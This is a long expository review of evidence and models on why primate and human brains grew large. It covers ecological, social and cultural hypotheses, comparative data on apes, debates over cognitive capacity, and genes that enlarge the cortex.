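In his 2024 paper, González-Forero followed the same model through evolutionary time instead of calculating only where evolution would end. In the lineage leading to *Homo sapiens*, the average adult brain grew from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg, which agrees fairly well with the fossils. Other lineages fit less well. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that the Neanderthal lineage evolves its final brain size much earlier than the fossils indicate, and that the average adult brain in the *Homo habilis* lineage swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g over evolutionary time before it settles. González-Forero then asked what selection had acted on. Fertility in the model depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which release eggs, so selection acts directly on follicles and on nothing else. Leaving out the sum over ages, brain size changes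 by

change in brain size = (mutation rate factor) × (genetic covariance of brain size with follicles) × (selection on follicles)

The covariance is positive if gene variants that produce a larger brain also tend to produce more follicles. In a difficult environment where continued learning remains useful, a female who grows a larger brain early gains more skill, gets more energy, and can grow more follicles later. If the covariance is zero, the brain doesn't evolve. González-Forero concludes that developmental constraints, the rules by which a body grows, caused the expansion by diverting selection for fertility towards the brain. In their joint paper, he and Gómez-Robles call the human brain a by-product of selection for something else.

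The model could not have shown direct selection for intelligence, because González-Forero assumed that survival is constant and that fertility depends only on follicles. In the early part of the expansion, females with larger brains still usually left more offspring because their skills brought in food, and most biologists would call that selection for larger brains.

More importantly, the outcome depends on the ancestor. Under the conditions that produce *Homo sapiens*, a lineage that started with large bodies evolved human-sized brains, but the brain shrank away in a lineage that started with small bodies. When females faced only ecological challenges, large brains evolved from small-bodied ancestors too. If real evolution works like this, two species could face the same problems and only one of them evolve a large brain, which would help explain why so few lineages evolved one. Comparisons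 across living species would also be less informative about what causes large brains to evolve.

### Changing environments and skilled hands

The cognitive buffer hypothesis holds that large brains evolved because they help animals survive in unpredictable environments. When its usual food runs out, a clever animal can find a substitute or a new way to get at food it had ignored. If so, primates in more seasonal habitats should have larger brains. But hunger also makes a large brain harder to sustain, so seasonality could have opposite effects on brain size that mask each other.

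Janneke van Woerden and colleagues (2012) separated two possible effects of seasonal food shortages on brain size in apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia. They compared how much the food supply in a habitat varies over the year with how much the animals' energy intake varies. Species whose intake varied more had smaller brains, as expected if lean months limit brain size. Species that kept their intake steadier than their habitat's food supply had larger brains, which supports the buffer hypothesis. The usual doubt about the direction of causation remains, because an animal with a large brain needs a steady diet whatever made its brain large.

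Skilled hands could also have made larger brains useful. *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) compared brain size with thumb length in 95 living and fossil primates. A longer thumb makes it easier to hold and turn small objects. The study controlled for hand size by comparing a bone at the base of the thumb with the matching bone of the index finger. For the same finger length, a doubling of brain mass went with a thumb about 8% to 9% longer. The relationship remained without the hominins.

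Nearly all the hominins had much longer thumbs, relative to the rest of their hands, than other primates. But when Baker and colleagues accounted for brain size, all of them except *Australopithecus sediba* fitted the general primate pattern. The pattern was the same in the 28 living species that people have seen using tools. Long thumbs are therefore not a specific adaptation to tools, and probably reflect finer handling of all kinds of objects, including food.

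Thumb length was linked to the size of the neocortex, not the cerebellum, as the researchers had expected. This complicates Shultz and Dunbar's conclusion about the neocortex because their analysis did not include dexterity, and the neocortex contains areas that control the hands as well as areas involved in social judgement. If species in large groups also tend to have skilled hands, some of the apparent effect of group size could be an effect of handling food.

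### Which pressures favour a general ability

A selection pressure can enlarge the brain without making an animal more intelligent across many domains. Foraging for fruit is the clearest example, because an animal that must find scattered trees needs a good memory for places, and selection could improve that memory alone. Something similar seems to have happened in chickadees, small birds that store food for the winter. Leadbeater and Thornton describe almost thirty years of research showing that harsh environments select for better spatial learning in these birds. Extractive foraging is more likely to select for general intelligence, because each nut, shell or nest may need a different sequence of actions. It also requires fine control of the fingers, though that is a specialised skill.

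Social life could also select for specialised abilities, such as recognising faces or remembering ranks. But rivals learn, so a trick that deceives a neighbour this week may fail next week, and an animal benefits from working out new ones. The cognitive buffer hypothesis gives the most direct reason for general intelligence, because animals can't evolve a specialised ability for a problem that their ancestors never met. However, the available evidence for it in primates mostly concerns seasons, and a dry season that returns every year is not a new problem. The González-Forero models can't show whether selection favoured general or specialised abilities, because they treat skill as a single quantity and so assume a general ability from the start.

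Shultz and Dunbar offer some evidence that the same abilities serve social life and foraging. They recorded whether eleven behaviours occurred in 68 primate genera. Tool use, extractive foraging, innovation and social learning tended to occur in the same genera as deception, coalitions and the policing of fights, and one component covering all seven explained 52% of the variation. Genera that scored higher on this component also did better on Deaner's scale of laboratory performance and lived in larger groups, but neither relationship explained more than about 15% of the variation. They think abilities such as suppressing an impulse and reasoning about causes are useful in both domains, but they still expect one to have been the original cause, because two pressures are unlikely to have been equally strong.

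Foraging and social life don't need to be equally strong pressures for both to be necessary. Suppose that the brain tissue for better self-control reduces a female's lifetime offspring by 0.3, but helps her wait for fruit to ripen, which adds 0.2, and hold back from fights she would lose, which adds another 0.15. The tissue would spread only if she gained both benefits. A specialised ability has to make up for its whole disadvantage in one domain, whereas a general one can combine small benefits from several. In that case it would be a mistake to ask whether food or social life was the real cause, and Leadbeater and Thornton regard the division between social and ecological intelligence as artificial. No one has measured these effects in a wild primate, so this remains a hypothesis, but it explains why selection might favour general intelligence over a set of separate skills, which a correlation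 between brain size and diet or group size cannot do.

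## Learning from others and the growth of culture

A young ape can learn which fruits are safe, and how to open each one, by watching its mother. Learning this alone would be slower, and the ape might poison itself. Van Schaik and Burkart (2011), in *Social learning and evolution*, based the cultural intelligence hypothesis on this advantage. It holds that opportunities to learn skills from others favored the evolution of larger brains and general learning ability.

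The hypothesis describes a loop. Where adults tolerate young animals close by, the young can watch and copy them, so they learn more skills, and learn them earlier. These skills help them live longer, so a large brain has more time to provide benefits that outweigh the energy it uses. The larger brain then learns better, both from others and alone, which adds to the skills the next generation can copy. Van Schaik and Burkart present the loop as a complement to the foraging and social hypotheses because it specifies when an animal can get the benefits those hypotheses describe.

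Learning from others could favour a general ability because what a young animal will have to copy isn't fixed in advance. One population may open nuts and another may fish for termites. To copy a technique, the young animal also has to pay attention, resist grabbing the food, remember the order of the steps and then practise by trial and error. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) argues that learning from others and learning alone share so many mechanisms that selection for one improves the other.

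Social learning could instead reduce the need for general intelligence. *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* (2017), a commentary on Burkart's article, points out that researchers often expect social learning to make an animal rely less on its own thinking. A monkey that eats whatever its neighbours eat doesn't need to work out what is edible. The effect probably depends on the skill. Copying a long sequence of actions takes much more intelligence than copying a choice of food, so only species with difficult skills to pass on should enter the feedback loop between culture and intelligence.

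Dunbar and Shultz object that the disadvantages of group life are too great for animals to have taken it up just to exchange information. They also cite a study of baboons in which a female's foraging skills at about the age of weaning predicted her lifetime success. They infer that she learns these skills before she has much contact with the wider group. Their objection is fair, but the loop only requires that animals already live together for some other reason. The baboon study is evidence against learning from the group, but not against learning from a mother, who is also the first teacher in van Schaik and Burkart's account.

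### Tests on living primates

If the hypothesis is right, species whose members learn more from each other should have larger brains and longer lives. Street, Navarrete and colleagues looked for these links in *Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history, sociality, and brain size* (2017). Their databases covered 184 primate species, according to *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*. They concluded that large brains, social life and long lives had promoted reliance on culture, which had then driven further increases in brain size and lifespan in some lineages.

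Street, Navarrete and colleagues (2019) reported in *Correction* that some of the body masses behind these results were wrong, and that three links disappeared once they had fixed them. Relative brain size was no longer associated with social learning, lifespan or group size. Their method produces a large set of plausible values for each effect. About 13% of the values for the effect of brain size on social learning had the wrong sign, compared with only 0.5% for the effect of lifespan. The lifespan link also remained when they excluded the great apes.

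The link between social learning and brain size, which the hypothesis most needed, therefore disappeared. This isn't decisive, because a regression that includes both brain and body size can miss a real effect, a problem that also affects Shultz and Dunbar's data. Social learning was still linked to lifespan, which fits the loop, but long-lived animals have more time to benefit from any kind of learning. Species with longer juvenile periods tended to have fewer reports of social learning, which is awkward for the hypothesis because a long youth should give them more time for it.

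Sumatran and Bornean orangutans allow a closer comparison, because the two species separated about a million years ago and have broadly similar brains. Wild Sumatrans, however, live at higher densities, tolerate each other better and have more learned skills. Those extra skills could come entirely from better opportunities to learn, so Forss and colleagues tested whether the species also differ in inherited ability. They gave 19 Sumatran and 14 Bornean orangutans in nine European zoos up to seven physical problems, such as getting honey out of a curved hole with a piece of rope. All the orangutans had been born in zoos and raised by their mothers under similar conditions.

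The odds of solving a task were more than six times as high for Sumatran orangutans as for Bornean ones. If a Bornean had a 50% chance, a Sumatran had roughly an 87% chance. The standard error is large enough that the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 30. Sumatrans also handled objects less roughly, took longer to taste an unfamiliar food and opened fewer lids of the wrong colour, so some of their advantage may come from patience.

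The more sociable species did better on problems with no social content, which is encouraging for the hypothesis. But this is only one pair of species, and they differ in other ways. Some of the Bornean animals may belong to a subspecies whose brain volume is 14% smaller than that of Sumatrans, and the zoos' breeding programme doesn't distinguish the subspecies.

### Toddlers against apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) used the name "cultural intelligence hypothesis" for a different idea. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, they proposed that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, communicating with them and working out what they want or know. Children use these skills to learn everything else their culture has to offer. A person could then become competent in many domains even if their general learning ability was not much better than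 an ape's to begin with.

The researchers tested this by giving the Primate Cognition Test Battery to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outscored the apes on every part of the battery. The table shows the share of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
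| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored twice as high on social ones. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), citing *Science*, reports that the researchers had picked an age at which children are about as good as chimpanzees at physical tasks. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and ten-year-old children would undoubtedly beat them. Herrmann and colleagues had a good reason to test toddlers, since older children have had years of schooling. But the tie on physical tasks shows that human social skills develop earlier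 than human physical skills, and can't show that humans and chimpanzees have equal general ability.

Two tasks also strongly affect the averages. In the social learning task, each participant had three trials to solve a problem after watching someone else solve it. Without this task, the children's lead on the social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. The other task was a single trial in which the participant had to rake in a reward with a stick, which 23% of the children and 74% of the chimpanzees managed. Without it, the children would lead on causality instead of tying, since they averaged 80% on the other three causality tasks and the chimpanzees averaged 63%.

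Herrmann and colleagues noticed the children's lead on those three tasks, and concede that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The children were also better than both apes at suppressing a wrong response, an ability that was correlated with higher scores on the physical tasks in all three species. Both findings suggest a broader difference than the social hypothesis predicts. A human also ran every test, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage in the social tasks. The researchers reply that boldness towards strangers and new objects was unrelated to social scores, and that earlier studies found no sign that the tester's species mattered.

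Timing is another problem for this version as an explanation of brain size. Herrmann and colleagues think the special social skills had probably not evolved in *Homo erectus*, whose brain growth was more like a chimpanzee's and who left few signs of differing local cultures. Yet the average *Homo erectus* brain was already more than halfway in size from that of *Australopithecus afarensis* to ours. If the skills did evolve later, something else must have driven the first half of the expansion.

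### A model of runaway culture

Van Schaik, Graber and colleagues found that young birds and mammals rely on information from others almost everywhere researchers have looked. So why hasn't the feedback between social learning and brain size led more species to evolve human-sized brains? Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) explored this question in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* by simulating 50 groups that began with ten animals each and evolved for 200,000 generations.

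Each simulated animal has a brain of size b and an amount of useful knowledge a, which can't exceed b. It inherits its brain size and its tendency to learn from others instead of alone. It also inherits a tendency to learn from animals other than its parent and an ability to pick out the most knowledgeable of them. Larger brains are more dangerous to have, and knowledge reduces the danger:

risk of dying before breeding = (b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

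Here λ is the survival value of knowledge, which is high in a rich environment where a little knowledge brings in a lot of food. An animal with an empty brain of size 50 has a 25% risk of dying, but if the brain is full and λ is 2, the risk falls to 3.4%. Groups with more knowledge can also support more members.

On average, an animal that learns alone acquires ζ × b, where ζ is its efficiency at working things out, and one that copies acquires τ times its teacher's knowledge, where τ is the fidelity of copying. If b is 20, ζ is 0.5 and τ is 0.9, learning alone yields 10 units, so copying is better only if the teacher knows more than about 11. If every animal copied its parent, average knowledge would shrink by a tenth each generation. But copying is imprecise, so some pupils end up by luck knowing more than their teachers. When the next generation chooses to learn from these pupils, their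 extra knowledge is passed on and knowledge can build up.

This can lead to cumulative culture, in which knowledge improves over generations beyond what one individual could invent. The researchers counted a simulated species as having cumulative culture when an animal with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the average level of knowledge alone. At that point, the growing stock of knowledge favours larger brains, which in turn hold more knowledge.

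Cultural growth rarely started because it requires several conditions at once. Copying must be very accurate. In simulations where animals initially learned only by themselves, copying accuracy (τ) had to be close to 100%, though above 85% was often enough if the animals were already copying each other. Individual learning must be good enough to produce something worth copying, but not so good that copying can't compete. The environment must also reward knowledge well.

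Finally, runaway growth was most likely when knowledge gave a slight advantage in breeding, as it might in a mostly monogamous species or one that shares the care of its young. If knowledge makes no difference to breeding, selection is too weak to cause it. If the most knowledgeable few have nearly all the young, brains grow quickly at first, but individual learning drives the growth. The population then loses the variation it would need to switch to copying others, and it often dies out.

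Social learning is hard to start because copying is useless in a population that knows little, and an animal with a larger brain than its parent can't fill the extra space by copying that parent. Muthukrishna and colleagues admit that they chose assumptions that disfavor social learning, so their model probably exaggerates the need for near-perfect copying. They also held the accuracy of copying (τ) fixed, whereas real animals could evolve to copy better.

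The model's fit to real primates is mixed. Among simulated species that rely mainly on social learning, brain size and group size correlate at 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. But among species with moderate social learning, which is where the researchers place chimpanzees, the model shows no clear relationship between brain size and the length of the juvenile period. In real primates that correlation is 0.61. The researchers respond that the second stage of learning in their model is closer to adolescence than to the whole juvenile period. Like the González-Forero models, this one assumes a general ability from the start, so it can't explain why that ability evolved.

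### Lost explorers

Joseph Henrich, one of the model's creators, goes further in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), arguing that humans owe their success more to knowledge accumulated over many generations than to individual reasoning. Most of what anyone knows came from other people, and people also wrote nearly all the text that language models train on.

His best-known evidence concerns European explorers who ran out of supplies. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded in the Australian interior, where the local Yandruwandha people lived partly on a fern called nardoo. The explorers ate it too, but they didn't know the full method of preparing it, and badly prepared nardoo destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills died. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. John Franklin's Arctic expedition had lost all 129 of its men a decade or so earlier, in a region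 where Inuit families had lived for generations.

A group can lose knowledge even in its own homeland. Henrich also describes the Inuit of north-west Greenland, who stopped making kayaks and bows after an epidemic in the 1820s killed the people who knew how. They went without for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island taught them to make both again.

These stories are not controlled comparisons. Many of Franklin's men were ill, and more than a hundred of them were trying to live where game supported only small, scattered groups. But the Greenland case is hard to dismiss, because intelligent adults who knew the landscape and knew that such boats had existed did not reinvent them.

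The cases do not explain where the knowledge came from. *The cognitive niche* treats human intelligence as an adaptation for using knowledge in a cooperative society, and gives reasoning a direct role in weapons, traps and ways of removing poison from plants. Somebody had to notice that a new way of preparing a plant made fewer people ill, even if nobody understood why. Learners also need ability. A chimpanzee raised in an Inuit camp would not learn to build a kayak, even with patient teachers. Henrich's own model supports a role for individual ability, since its simulated copiers evolved larger brains when they descended from animals that were good at learning alone.

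Henrich is probably right that individual reasoning explains little of why a hunter-gatherer thrives in the Arctic where a naval officer starves. But it explains much more of the difference between either of them and an ape. Culture could also have provided the food needed to grow the brains that made it possible. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* argues that humans can grow slowly and still raise larger families than other apes because they learn techniques for getting rich food from earlier generations, and because institutions such as marriage make men help feed children.

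### Do other animals build on what they learn?

Whiten and van Schaik observed in *The evolution of animal 'cultures' and social intelligence* that many animals learn from each other, but few maintain lasting traditions and even fewer have several. Two experiments published in 2024 make it hard to defend researchers' long-held view that only humans learn things from others that they couldn't have invented alone.

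Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues left a puzzle box with two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, for three months. Getting food out required several steps in order, and no chimpanzee managed it. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the technique. Alice Bridges and colleagues found something similar in bumblebees. Opening their box took two steps, and only the second brought a reward. No bee opened it unaided, and the researchers could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the first step. About a third of the bees that spent time with a demonstrator then learned the whole sequence without that extra reward.

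In both experiments people supplied the invention, so neither shows animals improving a technique over generations. The bee result also shows that an animal doesn't need a large brain to learn something too difficult for it to invent. Studies of pigeons and chimpanzees provide some evidence of improvement. In 2017 Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro repeatedly replaced one homing pigeon in each pair with an inexperienced bird, and the pairs' routes home became more direct over these "generations". Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) compared genetic traces of past migration among wild chimpanzees with the tools that each population uses. Populations that share the most complex sets of tools tended to have been linked by migration, as one would expect if chimpanzees had carried techniques between groups and added to them. This evidence is indirect, because nobody observed the additions.

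Cumulative culture is probably not unique to humans, but its breadth may be. The website Becoming Human notes that the few known cases in other animals each involve a single domain, such as song or migration routes. Pigeons can improve their route home only until it is straight. Humans keep combining techniques into new ones, and a child has to be able to learn whichever ones its elders use. This need selects for general intelligence much more strongly than the benefit of a slightly better route home does.

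## What changed between apes and humans

A chimpanzee raised in a human home learns far less than a child raised there. Opportunity to learn therefore can't fully explain the difference between the species, and something about the brain must have changed after the two lineages split. Psychologists disagree about what changed. Some think humans have more of a general capacity that apes also have, while others think humans gained a new mechanism, such as an ability to reason about relations or to share goals.

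### More of the same capacity

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that humans have more of the information capacity that apes also have. Information capacity is the amount of information that a brain can store, and pass between systems such as memory and attention, in a given time. They think that genetic changes raised this capacity throughout the human brain, and that this led to language, mathematics, complex tools and reasoning about other minds. They object that rival theories each explain only one human ability. For example, a special mechanism for grammar wouldn't explain why humans make better spears.

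If they are right, humans should do better than apes even on simple tasks with no social or linguistic content. In one such task, an animal sees three wooden objects, two of them alike, and must pick the odd one to get food. The table shows results that Cantlon and Piantadosi collected from other researchers' experiments.

| Task | Humans | Other primates |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the odd object, trials needed to reach 90% correct | 203 (aged 3–5), 96 (aged 6) | 2,208 (chimpanzees), 3,508 (monkeys) |
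| Telling sequences apart, trials needed to reach 90% correct | 30 | 400 (macaques) |
| Repeating a series of tapped positions | up to 6 | 3 or 4 (baboons) |
| Finding matching pairs among face-down cards | 12 cards | fewer than 4 (chimpanzees and macaques) |
| Learning to recognise new pictures | 2,500 in five hours | 3,500–5,000 in three to five years (baboons) |

These differences are large, and we would not expect them from a mechanism for grammar or for inferring what others think. But even a three-year-old has had a lot of practice with toys, pictures and games that adults set up, so some of the human lead may come from experience.

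Cantlon and Piantadosi also expect other primates to have some success at every supposedly human ability, and to fail when a task requires them to handle more at once. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchins learned to open a puzzle box in one or two stages by watching, but only children copied a three-stage solution. In another, a child and a bonobo grew up with similar language training. Over nine months of tests, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (words or meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water, so he understood that word order matters. But he had trouble when a sentence named two things to fetch, such as peas and sweet potatoes.

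They apply the same idea to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know or want. Among children aged three to five, the ability to handle several relations at once accounts for 80% of the age-related variation in understanding that others can have false beliefs. But most mental abilities improve between three and five and would account for some of the same variation, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

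### Why four items might matter

More memory could let an animal learn kinds of things that it otherwise couldn't learn at all. Cantlon and Piantadosi give the example of the sequence ABAB. A learner who can hold only AB or ABA in mind can't see that a unit has repeated, because the second AB isn't complete until the fourth letter.

An animal could continue the sequence ABAB just by learning that B follows A and A follows B, so ABBA is the better example. To recognise that CDDC follows the same rule as ABBA, a learner has to hold four items in mind, notice that the outer two match and the inner two match, and apply the rule to letters it has never seen together. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four parts.

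They tested the idea with a computer model that looks for the shortest program able to produce a sequence. For ABBABBABB, a program can repeat ABB three times instead of listing all nine letters. The researchers compared the length of each possible sequence with that of its shortest program. Sequences of fewer than four or five items generally had no program shorter than themselves. Even an ideal learner that could hold only that many items in memory would therefore have to memorize each sequence, and couldn't extend any pattern to new cases.

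A theorem about computers has also been used to argue that more memory allows a new class of computation. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of the input, it can recognise only "regular" patterns, which need a fixed number of memory states. It can't check whether a string of As is followed by equally many Bs, because it would have to count and the strings can be of any length. But the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length. Any real brain has a finite memory, so human and chimpanzee brains belong to the same class in the theorem's terms.

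The four-item limit doesn't clearly separate humans from apes either. According to the same review, baboons can repeat three or four positions. Chimpanzees with a year of practice generally performed within the human range at remembering the positions of five numerals flashed on a screen for less than a second. With six numerals, the chimpanzees were 65% correct and people were 80% correct. If four items were enough for human-like rules, chimpanzees should be able to learn many more of those rules than they do.

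The model also starts with operations such as pairing, repetition and recursion (applying a rule to its own output). It shows that a learner with these operations needs enough memory to use them. According to the rival theories, apes lack these operations, and the model can't show otherwise.

### Proposals for new machinery

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that only humans reason about relations between things independently of how those things look. In a typical test, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a pair of different shapes. Baboons and pigeons have learned a version with 16 pictures in each display, but they did worse when the displays had fewer pictures. Penn and colleagues concluded that the animals were judging how varied each display looked, which is easier with many pictures.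 This is a problem for the capacity view, because fewer pictures should demand less memory.

Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that chimpanzees can pass relational tests after learning tokens for "same" and "different", and that crows have matched pairs by relations of shape, colour and size. A fairer test would give apes two tasks that require remembering the same number of items, with only one requiring them to compare relations. If apes reliably passed the task without relations and failed the other, a lack of capacity would be a poor explanation for the failure.

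Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues proposed in *Symbols and Mental Programs* (2022) that humans describe the world to themselves in short mental programs made of symbols. A person can remember a square as "four equal sides, four right angles", while another primate has to remember how it looks. In an experiment by Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2021), people and baboons had to find the odd shape among six quadrilaterals. French adults, young children and Himba adults from Namibia with little schooling all did better when the other five shapes were regular, such as squares. Baboons that had learned the task did no better with regular shapes.

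This is good evidence that humans and baboons process shapes differently, and a general limit on the number of items doesn't explain the difference. But Philipp Schmidbauer and colleagues (2025) found that two carrion crows also did better with regular shapes, so the sensitivity is not unique to humans. Cantlon and Piantadosi also describe an experiment in which people and macaques learned sequences of symbols that they could extend either in simple order or as nested pairs. People from the United States and the Amazon tended to use nesting. Macaques did so only after extra training, and children with better working memory used it more than other children. To distinguish between the two theories, researchers could check whether apes ever benefit from a compact description of something they can already remember.

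Michael Tomasello and colleagues have argued that shared intentionality, the ability and desire to pursue a goal as "we", sets humans apart. In a 2006 study, Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello had an adult stop playing partway through joint games. Toddlers of 18 and 24 months tried to get the adult to continue, while three chimpanzees raised by humans never did. The games were simple and the toddlers' memories were limited, so it's hard to see how a larger information capacity would produce this behaviour. However, the study tested only three chimpanzees, and they may not have cared about the games.

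Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that humans may be born more interested in other people, but think this mainly affects how often a child meets something worth learning. Apes don't reach a child's level even when people give them far more social contact than usual. This suggests that a wish to share goals is not enough, but it doesn't show that the wish is unimportant. A study of apes that were highly motivated to cooperate would help distinguish the two views. The capacity view predicts that these apes would still fail at complicated joint tasks, while Tomasello's theory predicts that they would improve a lot.

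Stefano Ghirlanda, Johan Lind and Magnus Enquist made the proposal closest to the capacity view in *Memory for Stimulus Sequences* (2017). They analysed 108 experiments on 14 species and concluded that only humans reliably remember the order of arbitrary events. In their model, each thing an animal sees leaves a trace that fades. After a red light and then a green one, the green trace is stronger, so the animal can often tell red–green from green–red without remembering any order. The model predicts that the animal will keep confusing sequences that leave similar traces, however much it practises. In a later test by the same group, bonobos failed to tell two-item sequences apart even after some 2,000 trials, while people learned to do so within a few trials.

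The capacity view predicts slow learning in such cases, not permanent failure, so the bonobo result favours Ghirlanda and colleagues. But Yang Xie and colleagues (2022) trained macaques to reproduce sequences of two or three locations and recorded from neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Separate patterns of activity represented the first, second and third locations in the sequence. So some monkeys do represent order, at least for locations. Apes may find it much harder to remember the order of colours or sounds, but that would be a narrower difference than the one Ghirlanda and colleagues propose.

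None of these proposals explains all the results in the table of simple tasks, so humans probably have a greater general capacity. The baboons' results with shapes and the chimpanzees' behaviour in joint games suggest there are other differences too. But nobody has measured capacity independently of the tasks it is supposed to explain, and Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that measuring it directly is difficult. Until someone does, almost any failure by an ape can be attributed to a lack of capacity.

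### The parts of the brain

If humans mainly have more of what other primates have, the parts of the human brain should be about as large as expected in a primate brain of its size. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019) tested this in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, using a method that accounts for shared ancestry. They left all hominins out of the data and predicted that a primate with a human body mass would have a brain volume of 438 ml. Their figure for *Homo sapiens*, an average of fossil skulls, was 1,478 ml, or 238% larger. With the average of 1,330 ml for living people, the excess would still be about 200%.

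Azevedo's group had earlier calculated that the human brain was only 10% larger than expected for its body size. Miller and colleagues point out that this calculation ignored shared ancestry, and that including humans in the data used to make the prediction pulled the expected value towards the human one.

The human neocortex was also very large for our body size, but not for the size of the rest of the brain. In primates, the neocortex had grown relative to the rest of the brain only once, in the common ancestor of tarsiers, monkeys and apes. The cerebellum became relatively larger in the common ancestor of apes, long before hominins existed. This evidence supports the capacity view for the main divisions of the brain, but it doesn't cover smaller areas within the neocortex or how they connect.

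Researchers have argued longest about the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control. Chad Donahue and colleagues (2018) found that its share of the cortex's grey matter is 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and 1.9 times as large as in macaques. Mariana Gabi and colleagues (2016) counted neurons and found that about 8% of cortical neurons were prefrontal in both humans and other primates. No visible line separates the region from its neighbours, and the two teams drew its borders differently. A larger share doesn't prove that humans are exceptional, because the share rises with brain size in other primates. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that the human prefrontal cortex continues a trend that began in an ancestor we share with other apes.

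The evidence of reorganisation is better for the association areas, the parts of the cortex that combine information from several senses and from memory. In 2008 James Rilling and colleagues used brain scans to compare a bundle of fibres, the arcuate fasciculus, in humans, chimpanzees and macaques. In humans it reaches far into a part of the temporal lobe involved in word meaning, but in chimpanzees and macaques that connection is weak or missing. The stronger human connection might be a specific adaptation for language, or it might follow from growth, because areas far from those that handle sight, sound and touch may form new connections with each other as the cortex expands. Comparing apes with larger and smaller brains could help decide between these explanations, although even the largest ape brains are less than half the size of ours.

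Herculano-Houzel counted about 13 million neurons per gram in the human cortex and at least 18 million per gram in that of a rhesus macaque. This contradicts Cantlon and Piantadosi's suggestion that capacity rose because the human cortex became denser in neurons. If neurons explain the greater capacity, their number or connections must be the reason.

### Two genes that enlarge the cortex

Stem cells in the embryo produce the neurons of the cortex. At first most of them divide to make more stem cells, and later they increasingly produce neurons. If every stem cell divided into two stem cells one more time before producing neurons, there would be twice as many stem cells and potentially twice as many neurons, so a small change in timing can greatly enlarge the cortex.

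ARHGAP11B is a gene found only in humans and some of our extinct relatives. It arose about five million years ago, when an error in copying DNA duplicated part of an older gene. A later change to a single DNA letter altered how cells read the copy, giving its protein a new ending. Marta Florio and colleagues (2015) added the gene to the brains of mouse embryos, which then produced more of the stem cells that help build a large cortex. In some embryos the cortex, normally smooth in mice, began to fold. Michael Heide and colleagues (2020) gave the gene to marmosets, small monkeys with nearly smooth brains, and the fetuses developed a larger, more folded cortex.

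These experiments show what the gene does in animals that naturally lack it. To test whether humans need it, Jan Fischer and colleagues (2022) used brain organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Adding the gene to chimpanzee organoids roughly doubled the number of the relevant stem cells, and blocking it in human organoids reduced that number to about the chimpanzee level.

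NOTCH2NL is a group of genes that arose from partial copies of NOTCH2, which helps neighbouring cells signal to each other whether to remain stem cells. Chimpanzees and gorillas have copies too, but theirs don't work. Ian Fiddes and colleagues (2018) estimate that the human copies became functional three to four million years ago. When they deleted the genes from human organoids, stem cells turned into neurons sooner and the organoids stayed smaller. Ikuo Suzuki and colleagues (2018) added extra NOTCH2NL to human stem cells, which then multiplied for longer before producing neurons. People who lack the stretch of chromosome 1 that contains some of these genes often have small heads, and people with an extra copy often have large ones. The stretch also contains other genes, so NOTCH2NL may not be the only cause.

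Both mechanisms add neurons across the cortex instead of building a circuit for one ability, as the capacity view predicts. Lei Xing and colleagues (2021) reported that mice with ARHGAP11B did somewhat better on a test of flexible memory. But the researchers were looking for genes that affect stem cells, so it isn't surprising that they found genes that affect size. Another duplicated human gene, SRGAP2C, makes the connections between neurons more numerous and slower to mature, so human evolution changed the brain's wiring as well as its number of neurons.

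### How fast hominin brains grew

ARHGAP11B may be more than two million years older than the main growth of the hominin brain, so the gene can't have been enough on its own. Researchers disagree about when that growth began. According to *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, *Australopithecus* had a brain about as large as expected for a primate its size, and a steep rise began with *Homo* around 2.5 million years ago. Miller and colleagues use a different baseline, under which *Australopithecus afarensis* was already 59% above expectation.

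Miller and colleagues also concluded that the growth of hominin brains had accelerated, which would fit a feedback between brains and culture or between rivals trying to outwit each other. That conclusion rests on only nine kinds of hominin. A model with both acceleration and a steady trend towards larger brains fitted only slightly better than one with acceleration alone.

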